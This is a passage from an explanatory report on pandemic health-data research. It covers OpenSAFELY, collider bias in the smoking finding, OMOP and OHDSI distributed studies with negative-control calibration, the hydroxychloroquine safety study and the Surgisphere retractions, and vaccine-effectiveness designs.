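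Expiry dates forced the government to reconsider the notices and eventually to end the general ones, but only after four extensions. The regulations set no limit on how often a health secretary may renew a notice, and no one outside government has to agree. The 2025 directions give doctors' representatives a say over some projects, but they also leave the end date to the health secretary.

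## OpenSAFELY: analysing 17 million patient records in five weeks

OpenSAFELY did not exist when the pandemic began. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it in spring 2020 with TPP, a company that supplies record software to general practices. *Repeated antibiotic exposure and risk of hospitalisation and death following COVID-19 infection* reports that they had no funding in advance. The first analysis, of who was dying of COVID-19 in hospital, came five weeks after the project started, according to the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences' *OpenSAFELY delivers urgent results during the global COVID-19 emergency*.

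The team could work this fast because it did not have to collect any medical data. Practices in England had used TPP's system since 1998, entering diagnoses, prescriptions and test results as standard codes. By 2020 one data centre held the current records of 24 million people, about 40% of the population. Researchers had already used extracts from the system, and earlier studies had published lists of the codes for asthma, cancer and other conditions. The team could match these records to death certificates using the NHS number, which identifies each patient. Records on the same person joined from different sources are called linked records. The emergency notices of March 2020 supplied the legal basis.

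The team added software for analysing the records inside TPP's data centre. Building it, linking the data and producing results took five weeks in total, so the set-up took less than that. The set-up would have taken far longer if doctors had kept their notes on paper.

### How an analysis works

*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the mature design. TPP first prepares a version of the records without direct identifiers or doctors' free-text notes, and replaces each NHS number with a pseudonym, a code that stands for the patient. It rebuilds this database every week. Hospitals and other data holders supply their own records under matching pseudonyms.

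A researcher then writes code that defines whom to study and what to extract about them. This takes judgement, because doctors can record one disease under dozens of clinical codes and the researcher has to list those that count. Nab and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat a study of another database. The new sample differed in size from the original by 26%, partly because the original paper had not listed its codes for chronic lung disease. OpenSAFELY's users build their lists with a public tool that keeps every version.

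The code must also reduce each patient's history to a single row. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026), from the Oxford group that runs the platform, gives the example of a patient prescribed a statin in January, June and August 2025. The researcher's dataset would contain the first and last dates and the number of prescriptions, but not the full list. Researchers therefore have to decide what they need before they extract anything.

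Researchers test their code on dummy data, which the software generates at random in the same format as the real dataset. When the code works, they upload it to GitHub, a website for sharing software, and use OpenSAFELY's site to request a run. The code then runs automatically on the real records in the data centre. The researchers see only the resulting tables and graphs, inside a secure environment, and must ask permission to take them out.

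Staff check those results by hand before release, because even a table of totals can identify someone. If a table showed one death among transplant patients over 90 in a small town, neighbours might know who it was. The site also keeps a public log of every run. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop an analysis, but must publish it with the results, or within 12 months of first running it on real data.

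The first study had simpler arrangements. Only two of its authors could run code on the platform, and they released only results for groups of patients.

### Compared with copying the records

Researchers have traditionally received extracts of medical records to analyse on their own systems. Many data holders now use secure environments instead, where researchers work on the records through a remote desktop but cannot download them. OpenSAFELY restricts access further.

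| | Copies sent out | Typical secure environment | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers' data are | On their own systems | On a protected server | In the GP software supplier's data centre |
| What researchers can see | Individual records | Individual records | Dummy data and results for groups |
| Publication of code | Usually optional | Usually optional, after a privacy check | Compulsory |

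Removing names only partly protects patients, because someone who knows a patient can identify them from a few dates and diagnoses. Each copy of the records is another place they can leak from, and it soon goes out of date. OpenSAFELY avoids both problems, but patients still have to trust the people who check the results and the software suppliers, which already held their records.

The design also makes research easier to check. Researchers write their code outside the secure environment, so it contains no patient data and they can publish it. By January 2024, researchers had shared the code for all 59 completed papers that Nab and colleagues found, whereas a review of medical research in general put the share below 0.5%. The public log discourages researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking, because outsiders can see how many they ran.

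Research is slower and more awkward when researchers cannot look at the patient records. Dummy data do not reproduce the relationships in real records, so they cannot show whether a study is feasible, and Nab and colleagues concede that problems can take longer to solve this way. Studies that need the records of particular volunteers, such as UK Biobank, come under the separate directions of February 2026, which HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026) describes.

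### Who died of COVID-19

Williamson, Walker and colleagues published the full version of the first study, *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*, in *Nature* in July 2020. They followed 17,278,392 adults from 1 February to 6 May and counted 10,926 deaths related to COVID-19, or about one in 1,580 people. The five-week figure refers to an earlier version, posted on 7 May, which counted only deaths in hospital. That version covered about 17.4 million adults, according to the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences.

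The study's results are hazard ratios. The hazard is the rate at which people die at a given moment, among those still alive, and a hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. A ratio of 1.59 for men means that men were dying of COVID-19 at 1.59 times the rate of women who were similar on the other factors in the model. The model assumes that this ratio stays roughly constant during the study.

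| Group | Compared with | Adjusted for age and sex | Adjusted for all factors (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 50–59 | 38.29 | 20.60 (18.70–22.68) |
| Men | Women | 1.78 | 1.59 (1.53–1.65) |
| Black people | White people | 1.88 | 1.48 (1.29–1.69) |
| South Asian people | White people | 1.69 | 1.45 (1.32–1.58) |
| Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | 2.11 | 1.79 (1.68–1.91) |
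| Body mass index of 40 or more | Not obese | 2.66 | 1.92 (1.72–2.13) |
| Poorly controlled diabetes | No diabetes | 2.61 | 1.95 (1.83–2.08) |
| Organ transplant | No transplant | 6.00 | 3.53 (2.77–4.49) |
| Current smokers | Never smoked | 1.14 | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) |

A hazard ratio compares the risk in two groups but does not show how large either risk is. About one in 110,000 people under 40 died (54 of 5.9 million), so a condition that doubled that rate would still leave it very low. Among people aged 80 or over, about one in 175 died.

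The study was large enough to examine uncommon conditions. It included 20,001 people with organ transplants, of whom 69 died. It also covered people who never caught the virus, whereas CCP-UK enrolled only hospital patients. OpenSAFELY could therefore estimate who in the general population was dying, while CCP-UK had better information on what happened after admission.

The large number of patients did not make up for gaps in the records, however. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that ethnicity was missing for 26% of patients and that London was under-represented. Only 17% of London practices used TPP's system, although many of the early cases were in the city. Johns Hopkins University's review, *OpenSAFELY*, described the results as a striking replication of smaller studies but cautioned that they could not establish the cause of any of the differences.

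### Why smoking looked protective

Taken at face value, the fully adjusted figure for smoking means that smokers died at 0.89 times the rate of people who had never smoked. Within weeks, *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)* (Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards, 2020) pointed out that the first version of the paper had described "a slight protective effect".

The problem comes from adjusting for diseases that smoking causes. Suppose there are 100,000 smokers and 100,000 people who have never smoked, all of the same age. In each group, 5,000 people have an inherited lung disorder, and smoking has given lung disease to another 19,000 of the smokers. An epidemic kills 0.1% of people with healthy lungs, 0.2% of those with lung disease from smoking and 0.4% of those with the inherited disorder. The investigators know who has lung disease but not what caused it.

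| | Deaths among smokers | Deaths among those who never smoked | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | 76 of 76,000 | 95 of 95,000 | 1.00 |
| Lung disease | 58 of 24,000 | 20 of 5,000 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 134 of 100,000 | 115 of 100,000 | 1.17 |

Smoking only causes harm in this example, and smokers overall die at 1.17 times the rate of non-smokers. To adjust for lung disease, a statistician compares smokers and non-smokers within each of the first two rows and averages the results. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard weighted average, gives a ratio of 0.89. The first row shows no harm because the smokers who were harmed are no longer in it. In the second row, smokers look safer because all the non-smokers with lung disease have the more dangerous disorder. Statisticians call this second distortion collider bias.

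Williamson and colleagues looked for such an effect by adding the other factors one at a time. Adjusting for age and sex alone gave 1.14, and adding chronic respiratory disease lowered it to 0.98. They then fitted a model with only age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, none of which smoking is likely to change much. It gave 1.07 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.18). They concluded that the data did not support a protective effect and that any increase in risk from smoking was probably small.

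This explanation may be incomplete for younger adults. *Post-publications supplement to Williamson, E.J., Walker, A.J., Bhaskaran, K. et al*, published later, gives separate results by age. Among people under 70, current smokers had a ratio of 0.86 after adjustment for age and sex alone, and 0.62 after full adjustment. Adjusting for lung disease cannot explain the 0.86, because that model did not include lung disease. Smokers may have been less exposed to the virus, or people who fell ill may have given up smoking, leaving a healthier group of current smokers. The supplement does not test either possibility.

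Westreich and colleagues called the broader error the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where such results often appear in a paper. The error is to read each factor's number in one large model as the effect of that factor. A model that correctly estimates the effect of diabetes may have to adjust for smoking, but a model for smoking should usually leave diabetes out, because smoking makes diabetes more likely. They urged the team to state whether it was studying causes or making predictions, and to improve or remove the table and graph that could lead readers to make this mistake.

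*Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* says the study was meant to describe who was dying, which helps researchers plan later studies of causes. The team agreed that readers should not treat the results as causal, and said it had clarified this and dropped the ambiguous term "risk factors" after comments on the first version. This is a reasonable defence, but the published paper kept a table with all the adjusted figures side by side.

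### A French decree that relied on the study

The French government soon used those figures for a purpose they were unsuited to. In May 2020 it had listed the medical conditions that allowed employees to stay off work with partial pay, and on 29 August it shortened the list by decree. To defend the decree in court, the health ministry supplied a link to the *Nature* paper and reproduced a graph of its hazard ratios.

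The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 15 octobre 2020* (2020), an order from France's highest administrative court, suspended the shorter list. The judge found that the study could not explain all the government's choices, notably why diabetes and obesity now counted only when a person over 65 had both. A French study that the ministry also cited offered only hypotheses. The OpenSAFELY team's supplement gives a further reason to doubt this choice, because the ratio for poorly controlled diabetes was 2.94 in people under 70, compared with 1.95 for all adults. The absolute risk was lower at those ages, but the condition raised it proportionally more.

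Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy*, identified another problem, which correct adjustments would not have fixed. The study measured mortality, the share of the whole population who died, but the French government needed to know fatality, the share of infected people who die. In their invented example, people with chronic lung disease take more care and are half as likely to catch the virus, but are four times as likely to die if they do. Their mortality is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2 times that of other people. An official who takes the 2 as their relative risk of dying once infected will underestimate that risk by half, and sending them back to work may remove the caution that kept their mortality down.

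OpenSAFELY's openness helped critics examine the study quickly but did not prevent the misreading. Tennant (2020), in *Table 2 Fallacy*, uses the paper to argue that even a fully transparent model can produce misleading numbers, because understanding them requires causal knowledge that is not in the data. A separate analysis for each causal question would have taken longer than five weeks. The team published the descriptive results first, and could have put a plainer warning beside each figure that readers were likely to misuse.

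### Coverage and use in 2025 and 2026

The team later extended the platform to EMIS, the other large supplier of GP software. *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care* describes an analysis of 58 million records in which the same code ran separately at each company. Nab and colleagues report that by 2024 OpenSAFELY could analyse the records of more than 99% of England's population.

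That figure overstates what was available for studying other diseases at the start of 2026. The 2025 directions told practices to let their suppliers switch on the wider service, and over 80% had agreed, according to the minutes of OpenSAFELY's January oversight meeting (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The service still had to restart at Optum, which now runs the EMIS system, and a contract with TPP was in preparation. If the practices that have not agreed serve different kinds of patients, results may not hold for the whole country.

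OpenSAFELY opened to applications for research on any disease in February 2026. *What makes OpenSAFELY special* (2026) counts over 200 projects and 100 published outputs from 30 organisations by that spring. One of the newer studies, *Recording of Pharmacy First consultations in general practice records in England* (2026), examined what GP records contain about a scheme in which pharmacists treat minor conditions. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences reports that a £17 million investment by Wellcome, a medical research charity, is adding records from NHS Talking Therapies so that researchers can study which psychological treatments work for which patients.

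NHS England now charges £25,000 per project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* calls the charge an annual licence, which would make long projects considerably more expensive. The fee is small compared with the cost of collecting new data on millions of people, but it could exclude researchers without a grant. It does not reflect the full cost of the service, because the software companies have contributed work for free. NHS England's contract for the platform was due to expire in November 2026, and in January the organisers were hurrying to renew it.

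The platform's restrictions can make proposals hard to judge. In March 2026 NHS England's data advisers supported a University of Nottingham evaluation of the pharmacy scheme, but complained that the application did not specify exactly which data it would use and that they found it difficult to tell whether the data would answer the question (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2026). At the same meeting they declined to support a University of Manchester project on identifying pregnancies in the records until the applicants had clarified its open-ended scope and Oxford's role.

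Approval can also take longer than the original project did. The first round of applications opened in February 2026 and closed on 30 April, with decisions promised by 31 May, so a team that applied on the opening day could wait three months or more. In 2020 the researchers built the platform and delivered their first analysis in less than half that time. In an emergency, approval could now take longer than the research unless NHS England gives urgent studies a faster route.

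## Common data models and distributed networks in the pandemic

OpenSAFELY's first analysis was fast partly because all its records came from one software supplier in the same format. In a study across several countries, hospitals, family doctors and insurers use different codes for the same illness and arrange their tables differently, so researchers may have to rewrite an analysis for every database. A common data model removes most of that work. Each data holder converts its records in advance into an agreed structure and vocabulary, so the same code runs on every database.

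One such model is OMOP, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. An international research community called OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) maintains the model and uses it to run studies.

### Converting a record

Atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, has the code 427.31 in an American version of the international disease classification, G573000 in the Read codes used by British family doctors, and 49436004 in SNOMED, an international medical vocabulary. Ostropolets, who leads the vocabulary chapter of OHDSI's handbook, explains that OMOP treats the SNOMED term as standard and links the other codes to it. Searching for the standard term therefore finds patients recorded under any of these codes.

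In the same handbook, Blacketer, in *The Common Data Model*, converts the record of an Englishwoman with painful periods. Some of the entries look like this:

| Original record | Converted record |
|---|---|
| Sex: F | 8532 (female) |
| Diagnosis: 266599000 (painful periods, in SNOMED) | 194696 (the same diagnosis) |
| Drug: 69842087651 (an American product code) | 1127433 (paracetamol tablets) |
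| 60 tablets, enough for 30 days from 6 January 2010 | Treatment from 6 January to 5 February 2010 |

The last row contains a guess, because nobody recorded when the woman stopped taking the tablets. The conversion assumes that she took them all, so her converted record would look the same if she had stopped after a week.

Conversion also loses detail. The American classification has a code for "Bitten by goose", but SNOMED has no such term, so OMOP records it as "Peck by bird". A single code for hepatitis E with coma becomes two records, one for each condition. If a code has no suitable match, the converted entry is 0. OMOP keeps the original code alongside the new one, but standard analyses ignore the original.

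The losses vary greatly between databases. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* describes a conversion of British records that matched 97% of the events family doctors had entered in Read codes, but only 54% of laboratory results. It matched only 63% of the drug codes in use, but these accounted for 93% of the drug records because the unmatched codes were mostly rare. According to *Transformation and Evaluation of the MIMIC Database*, another team matched 90% of diagnosis records in an American intensive care database but only 38% of drug records. The converted database would have been adequate for counting diagnoses but poor for studying treatments.

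Data holders must also keep the conversion up to date. While a team was converting Estonian health data, OHDSI withdrew standard status from one of its two cancer vocabularies, which meant extra work. The team found that ambiguous local codes were the hardest to match (*Transforming Estonian health data to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership*).

### How a distributed study runs

In a distributed network, the records stay where they are. A coordinating team publishes a protocol, lists the codes that define each group of patients, and writes the analysis as a software package. Each data holder gets approval or a waiver from its own ethics board, runs the package on its own computers, and returns only counts and estimates. To protect patients' privacy, it may report any count below five as "fewer than five".

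The team then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest method, the weight *w* of each database is one divided by the square of its standard error, and

pooled log hazard ratio = Σ(*w* × log hazard ratio) / Σ*w*.

Suppose one database gives a hazard ratio of 1.30 with a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale, and another gives 1.10 with a standard error of 0.20. Weighting each log hazard ratio by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 100 and 25 and a pooled ratio of 1.26. Pooling makes little sense if the databases disagree by much more than chance would explain, so a careful protocol sets a limit on disagreement in advance.

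### Negative controls

Negative controls help show how much unrecorded confounding affects a comparison between two drugs. A negative control is a drug and an outcome that researchers have good reason to think are unrelated. *Objective study validity diagnostics* gives the example of a study that compares heart attack risk on two blood pressure drugs, then runs the same comparison for ingrown nails. Neither drug causes ingrown nails, so the hazard ratio should be about 1. If it is well above 1, the groups probably differ in some other way, such as how often they see a doctor.

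One control could mislead by chance, so researchers use many and look at the average error and its spread. They can then correct the main result, which is called empirical calibration. Suppose a study finds a hazard ratio of 1.40 with a standard error of 0.12 on the log scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 1.77, so the drug appears harmful. But the negative controls in the same data are too high by 0.10 on average, again on the log scale, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15 beyond what chance would produce. Calibration subtracts the average error and adds the spread to the uncertainty:

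(ln 1.40 − 0.10) / √(0.12² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.23.

A result needs a z-score of at least 1.96 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The calibrated hazard ratio is 1.27, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.85, which includes 1, so the study no longer provides good evidence of harm.

This simple version assumes that the bias is the same whether or not a drug has a real effect. Researchers can avoid this assumption by adding positive controls, which have a real effect of known size, as *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes. In the simulations in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, calibration kept false alarms close to the intended rate but missed more real effects.

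The method works only if the same bias affects both the controls and the main result. A difference in diagnoses of ingrowing nails may show that one group sees doctors more often, but it is unlikely to show that doctors gave one antibiotic to patients with more serious chest infections.

### Four days in March 2020

OHDSI had set aside time in March 2020 to present its work, but used that time for COVID-19 research instead. The online event ran for 88 hours, from 26 to 29 March. OHDSI (2020) counts 351 participants from 30 countries, nine draft protocols, 13 packages of study code and 355 definitions of patient groups. Thirty-seven data holders signed up to run the studies.

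These totals measure activity more than useful findings, and some of the work was done before the four days began. Volunteers had already collected research questions, surveyed possible data sources, and added COVID-19 diagnoses and tests to the vocabulary, according to EHDEN's *OHDSI uses healthcare data to inform COVID-19 healthcare decisions*. EHDEN is a European project that supports converting health records to OMOP. An organiser quoted in OHDSI's *88 Hours* said the event had relied on the existing community and infrastructure.

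In one of the first studies, a team used American data to build a model that predicted which patients with symptoms would need to go to hospital, then tested it on South Korean data. OHDSI describes this as the first such test of a prediction model on COVID-19 patients from a separate database. Testing abroad is demanding because a model's predictions may depend on practices specific to one health system, such as how readily its doctors admit people. The test was much easier to run because both databases were in the same format.

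### The hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin study

The event's most influential study examined the safety of hydroxychloroquine. Doctors who tried it against COVID-19 often added the antibiotic azithromycin, although both drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm. Hardly any database yet held enough treated COVID-19 patients, so the team studied people with rheumatoid arthritis, who had taken hydroxychloroquine for years. Lane, Weaver and colleagues (2020) posted the results in *Safety of hydroxychloroquine, alone and in combination with azithromycin* on 10 April, 15 days after the event began.

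The journal version, *Risk of hydroxychloroquine alone and in combination with azithromycin*, followed in August. It used 14 databases from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Britain and the United States, with records going back to September 2000. The team compared 956,374 people starting hydroxychloroquine with 310,350 starting sulfasalazine, another arthritis drug. It also compared 323,122 people who took hydroxychloroquine plus azithromycin with 351,956 who took hydroxychloroquine plus amoxicillin, a different antibiotic.

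To make the groups comparable, the team used everything in each patient's earlier record to calculate a propensity score, the probability of receiving one treatment rather than the other. It then compared patients with similar scores and calibrated the results with negative controls. Before looking at the results, it checked how well these steps had worked and excluded analyses in which the groups still differed too much. A second analysis compared each person's time on hydroxychloroquine with their time off it, which removes the effect of any difference between people that stays constant over time.

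| Comparison | Outcome | Calibrated hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine or sulfasalazine, first 30 days | Death from heart or circulatory disease | 1.36 (0.51–3.63) |
| Hydroxychloroquine or sulfasalazine, long-term use | Death from heart or circulatory disease | 1.65 (1.12–2.44) |
| Adding azithromycin or amoxicillin, first 30 days | Death from heart or circulatory disease | 2.19 (1.22–3.95) |
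| Adding azithromycin or amoxicillin, first 30 days | Heart failure | 1.22 (1.02–1.45) |
| Adding azithromycin or amoxicillin, first 30 days | Chest pain or angina | 1.15 (1.05–1.26) |

The team found no consistent increase in any of 16 serious outcomes during the first 30 days of treatment with hydroxychloroquine without azithromycin.

The evidence on deaths is limited despite the large number of patients. Many of the databases do not record deaths reliably, so the figure of 2.19 comes from only two, both American. Heart or circulatory disease killed 55 of the 29,831 people taking azithromycin and 24 of the 32,526 taking amoxicillin. Of these 79 deaths, 64 were in the records of the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients are mostly older men. The absolute risk before any adjustment was small, at about one death in 540 people with azithromycin and one in 1,360 with amoxicillin.

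Some confounding may remain too. In one insurance database, 62.5% of the azithromycin group had a record of acute respiratory disease, compared with 50.7% of the amoxicillin group. The propensity scores balanced the recorded diagnoses but could not account for any unrecorded differences in infection severity.

### What regulators did with it

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's medicines regulator, cited the first version in a warning about heart problems on 23 April, four weeks after the event began (EMA's *COVID-19*). The agency had to correct its description of the scope of the studies it cited. Its warning concerned heart rhythm, whereas the OHDSI study had found increases in deaths, heart failure and chest pain. Lane and colleagues thought that rhythm disturbances probably caused the extra deaths, but they could not confirm this with their data.

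Britain's regulator, the MHRA, reviewed the journal version together with other evidence. Its *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, in combination with macrolide antibiotics* (2022) calls the journal version the best available source on the combination and reports new warnings for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine, azithromycin and two related antibiotics. The agency was more cautious about the deaths linked to long-term use, because that finding came from two American databases and a British one did not show it. The British database recorded seven such deaths with hydroxychloroquine and 25 with sulfasalazine. Publishing only the pooled figure would have hidden this disagreement between the databases.

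The network gave regulators timely evidence about a possible harm, but only indirect evidence about COVID-19 patients, who often took higher doses. Finding out whether the drug helped them required randomised trials such as RECOVERY.

### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study that appeared to directly answer the question about COVID-19 patients. Its stated sample was 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and it linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a little-known American company whose founder was one of the four authors. According to Live Science, the company said it drew records directly from its hospital customers' systems.

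The paper disrupted trials almost immediately. Britain's regulator paused British enrolment in COPCOV, the prevention trial described earlier, according to MORU, the Bangkok research unit that led it. The World Health Organization halted the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial, and France and other countries asked investigators to pause theirs.

More than 180 scientists signed a letter listing apparent inconsistencies and asking for the data (BuzzFeed News, *A Major Study That Raised Concerns About Hydroxychloroquine Has Been Retracted*). The other three authors then arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, client contracts or its audit report, citing confidentiality, according to New Atlas. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) withdrew the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine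 with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data the same day. The World Health Organization had announced on 3 June that its trial would resume because its monitoring board had found no safety concerns (CIDRAP, *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*).

OHDSI's data holders do not hand over patients' records either, so confidentiality was not in itself a suspicious reason for refusing. But Lane and colleagues named all 14 databases, so a sceptic could ask the organisations that held them whether they had taken part. The team registered the study on 2 April and published the protocol, the code and the results from each database, so other researchers with access to one of the databases could run the same code and compare results. If *The Lancet* had required even a list of the hospitals,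 reporters and scientists could have telephoned some of them within a day.

A dishonest data holder could still invent its own results, but these rules would limit the damage because the results would appear beside those of other databases, and a large discrepancy would attract questions.

### A central alternative: N3C

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which the US National Institutes of Health set up in 2020, pooled patient records in one place instead. Hospitals sent individual patients' records, without names, to a secure government system where approved researchers could analyse them. Hospitals could use any of four common data models, and a central team converted everything to OMOP.

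A team that holds the data centrally can examine individual records. If one hospital's patients seem to weigh twice as much as everyone else's, the team can see that the hospital is probably reporting pounds and correct the figures. The coordinators of a distributed study see only totals and must ask the data holder to investigate. Researchers can also change a central analysis without waiting for a dozen organisations to run it again. Many outsiders work on the same central records, so a fictitious database would be hard to sustain.

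The main disadvantage is that every hospital must agree to let patients' records leave its control, and a security failure could expose all of them at once. The law may also prevent such a collection across national borders. N3C opened to researchers in September 2020, five months after OHDSI posted its hydroxychloroquine results. Much of that difference arose because OHDSI's partners had converted their databases before the pandemic, while N3C had to build its collection during it.

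### Repeated errors and false precision

Critics of common data models point out that a conversion error can repeat at every site. If the shared vocabulary links a code to the wrong disease, ten databases may agree and all be wrong. Users of OMOP reply that they run extensive checks, more than 3,000 according to *Integrating real-world data from Brazil and Pakistan*. These checks are good at finding missing or impossible values, such as a treatment that starts before the patient was born, but are less likely to detect a plausible diagnosis that is wrong. Repeating an important analysis with the original codes, which OMOP preserves, is a better test. One advantage of a shared vocabulary is that a correction reaches every database that installs the update.

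The other common objection is that huge samples make biased results look certain. Suppose bias makes a harmless drug appear to raise a risk by 10%. With 500 cases in each group, the confidence interval runs from about 0.97 to 1.25, and a sensible reader would reserve judgement. With 20,000 cases in each group, the same bias produces an interval of 1.08 to 1.12, which looks like proof that the drug is harmful.

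Negative controls are a good way to address this problem, because a large sample also measures their errors precisely. Calibration then widens the interval to reflect the bias that the controls reveal. It cannot correct a bias that the controls do not share, but using a varied network of databases can help with this. If doctors in several countries prescribe a drug for different reasons, the same confounding is less likely to appear in every database. That argument is weak for the evidence on azithromycin deaths, which came from two databases in one country.

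### DARWIN EU in 2025 and 2026

EMA now has a permanent distributed network, DARWIN EU, which also uses OMOP. By February 2026 it had 40 data partners in 18 European countries, and 73 of its studies had finished or were under way in the preceding year, according to EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*. Most of its work is unrelated to emergencies. One study followed more than 40,000 people taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. It found that the loss was rare and mostly happened in the first two months of treatment. EMA's safety committee used this finding, with other evidence, to recommend less frequent blood tests.

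Researchers can also use the network to repeat a study easily. They first examined the use of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when supplies were short, then repeated the study with newer data and more partners. EMA uses such studies to monitor demand for medicines, including those likely to be needed in a public health emergency.

Of the 27 people who answered a survey after requesting a study, about 30% said the results had supported a formal regulatory decision. Several complained that results varied too much between countries and asked for more consistent coding. A common data model has therefore not fully solved the problem of inconsistent coding, though some of the variation reflects real differences in patients and health care.

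DARWIN EU's studies take a median of 4.8 months from approval of the protocol to results, while regulators sometimes need an answer within weeks. Local ethics boards take a median of 23 days to approve a study, with a range of 14 to 78. Eight partners have reduced this delay by getting advance approval for a whole class of studies, as the British umbrella protocol does for diagnostic tests. EMA expects only limited further gains in speed and is now focusing on the quality of data and reports. OHDSI's volunteers were much faster in March 2020, but they were working on an emergency with partners who had agreed to give it priority. To match that pace in the next emergency, DARWIN EU would need more of its partners to have standing approvals and staff free to run urgent studies first.

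## National linked records and vaccine effectiveness, 2021

Mass vaccination against COVID-19 began in December 2020. Large trials had shown that the vaccines worked, but governments soon had questions the trials could not answer. Researchers in Scotland, Israel and the Nordic countries answered some of them within weeks or months by following large populations through existing medical records.

The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine gave it to 21,720 people. Dagan, Barda and colleagues (2021), in *BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Mass Vaccination Setting*, note that the trial's estimate of protection against severe illness rested on 10 cases, and that the trial admitted people with chronic diseases only if their condition was stable. Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If a vaccine causes a dangerous blood clot in one person in 40,000, a trial this large would more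 likely than not record none.

Other questions arose only after the trials had begun, as new variants spread and Britain delayed second doses until 12 weeks after the first, although Pfizer had recommended three. The trials were also poorly suited to measuring how long protection lasted, because organisers soon began telling participants which injection they had received and offering the vaccine to the placebo group.

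### Records joined by a personal number

To study vaccines outside a trial, researchers need to know who received which vaccine and when, who then fell ill, and how healthy each person was beforehand. Different organisations usually hold these facts. In Scotland, family doctors, laboratories, hospitals and vaccination centres all record a patient's Community Health Index number, so researchers can use it to link the records, as OpenSAFELY did with the NHS number. Denmark gives every resident a similar number.

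In Israel, residents must belong to one of four non-profit health insurers, and all health systems use the same personal identifier, according to *Assessment of Effectiveness of 1 Dose of BNT162b2 Vaccine for SARS-CoV-2 Infection*. The study used records from Maccabi, which insures a quarter of the population. The researchers posted a first estimate on 29 January 2021, about 40 days after Israel began vaccinating. They found 51% fewer infections on days 13 to 24 after the first dose than on days 0 to 12.

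A shared number is less useful if the records arrive late. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint from Scotland looking at hospitalisations in Scotland*, the drug safety researcher Stephen Evans says Scotland had a system for recording data when patients entered hospital, while in England such data generally became available only at the end of their stay.

### Effectiveness and matched cohorts

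Vaccine effectiveness is the proportional reduction in risk among vaccinated people in ordinary use:

vaccine effectiveness = 1 − relative risk.

Suppose that 20 of 100,000 vaccinated people and 200 of 100,000 unvaccinated people go into hospital with COVID-19. The relative risk is 0.1, so the vaccine is 90% effective against hospital admission. In this example, 0.02% of vaccinated people go into hospital, so 90% effectiveness does not mean that 10% of them do.

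The calculation is misleading if the two groups differed before vaccination. One remedy is a matched cohort that imitates a randomised trial. Researchers first specify the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join and when follow-up would begin. Each day they pair every newly vaccinated person with a similar person who is still unvaccinated, then follow both from that date. They use the same start date because infection rates can change greatly within weeks. If the unvaccinated person later gets the vaccine, follow-up ends for both.

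Matching works only for differences that appear in the records. Suppose the records don't show frailty, and 5% of vaccinated people are frail, compared with 15% of unvaccinated people, because doctors postpone vaccinating some very ill patients. Suppose also that without a vaccine, 1% of frail people and 0.1% of others would go into hospital with COVID-19, and that the vaccine prevents 60% of these admissions. Among 100,000 people in each group, 58 vaccinated and 235 unvaccinated people would go into hospital, so the vaccine would appear to be 75% effective. A vaccine that prevented no admissions would appear to be 38% effective.

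If the records show who is frail, researchers can match on frailty and recover the vaccine's true effectiveness. Otherwise, they can check for bias in the first days after vaccination. The Pfizer vaccine took about 12 days to start preventing illness, so any apparent protection before then is a sign of bias. These early days serve as a negative control, like the unrelated outcomes OHDSI used to check its drug studies.

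Another way to reduce the bias is to choose a comparison group that has not yet had a chance to refuse vaccination. Mason, Whitston and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine on COVID-19 infection and hospitalisation*, compared vaccinated people in England aged 80 to 83 with people aged 76 to 79 who were not yet eligible. The younger group should have contained its usual share of frail people, but the researchers had to allow for the difference in age.

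### The test-negative design

In a test-negative study, researchers compare people who have similar symptoms and have all taken a test. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative, and so presumably have another illness, are the controls. If the vaccine works, vaccinated people should be less common among the cases than among the controls:

vaccine effectiveness = 1 − (vaccinated cases / unvaccinated cases) ÷ (vaccinated controls / unvaccinated controls).

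This comparison's main advantage is that it accounts for differences in how readily people seek a test. If vaccinated people are twice as likely to get tested when they are ill, their positive and negative tests both double, and the estimate stays the same.

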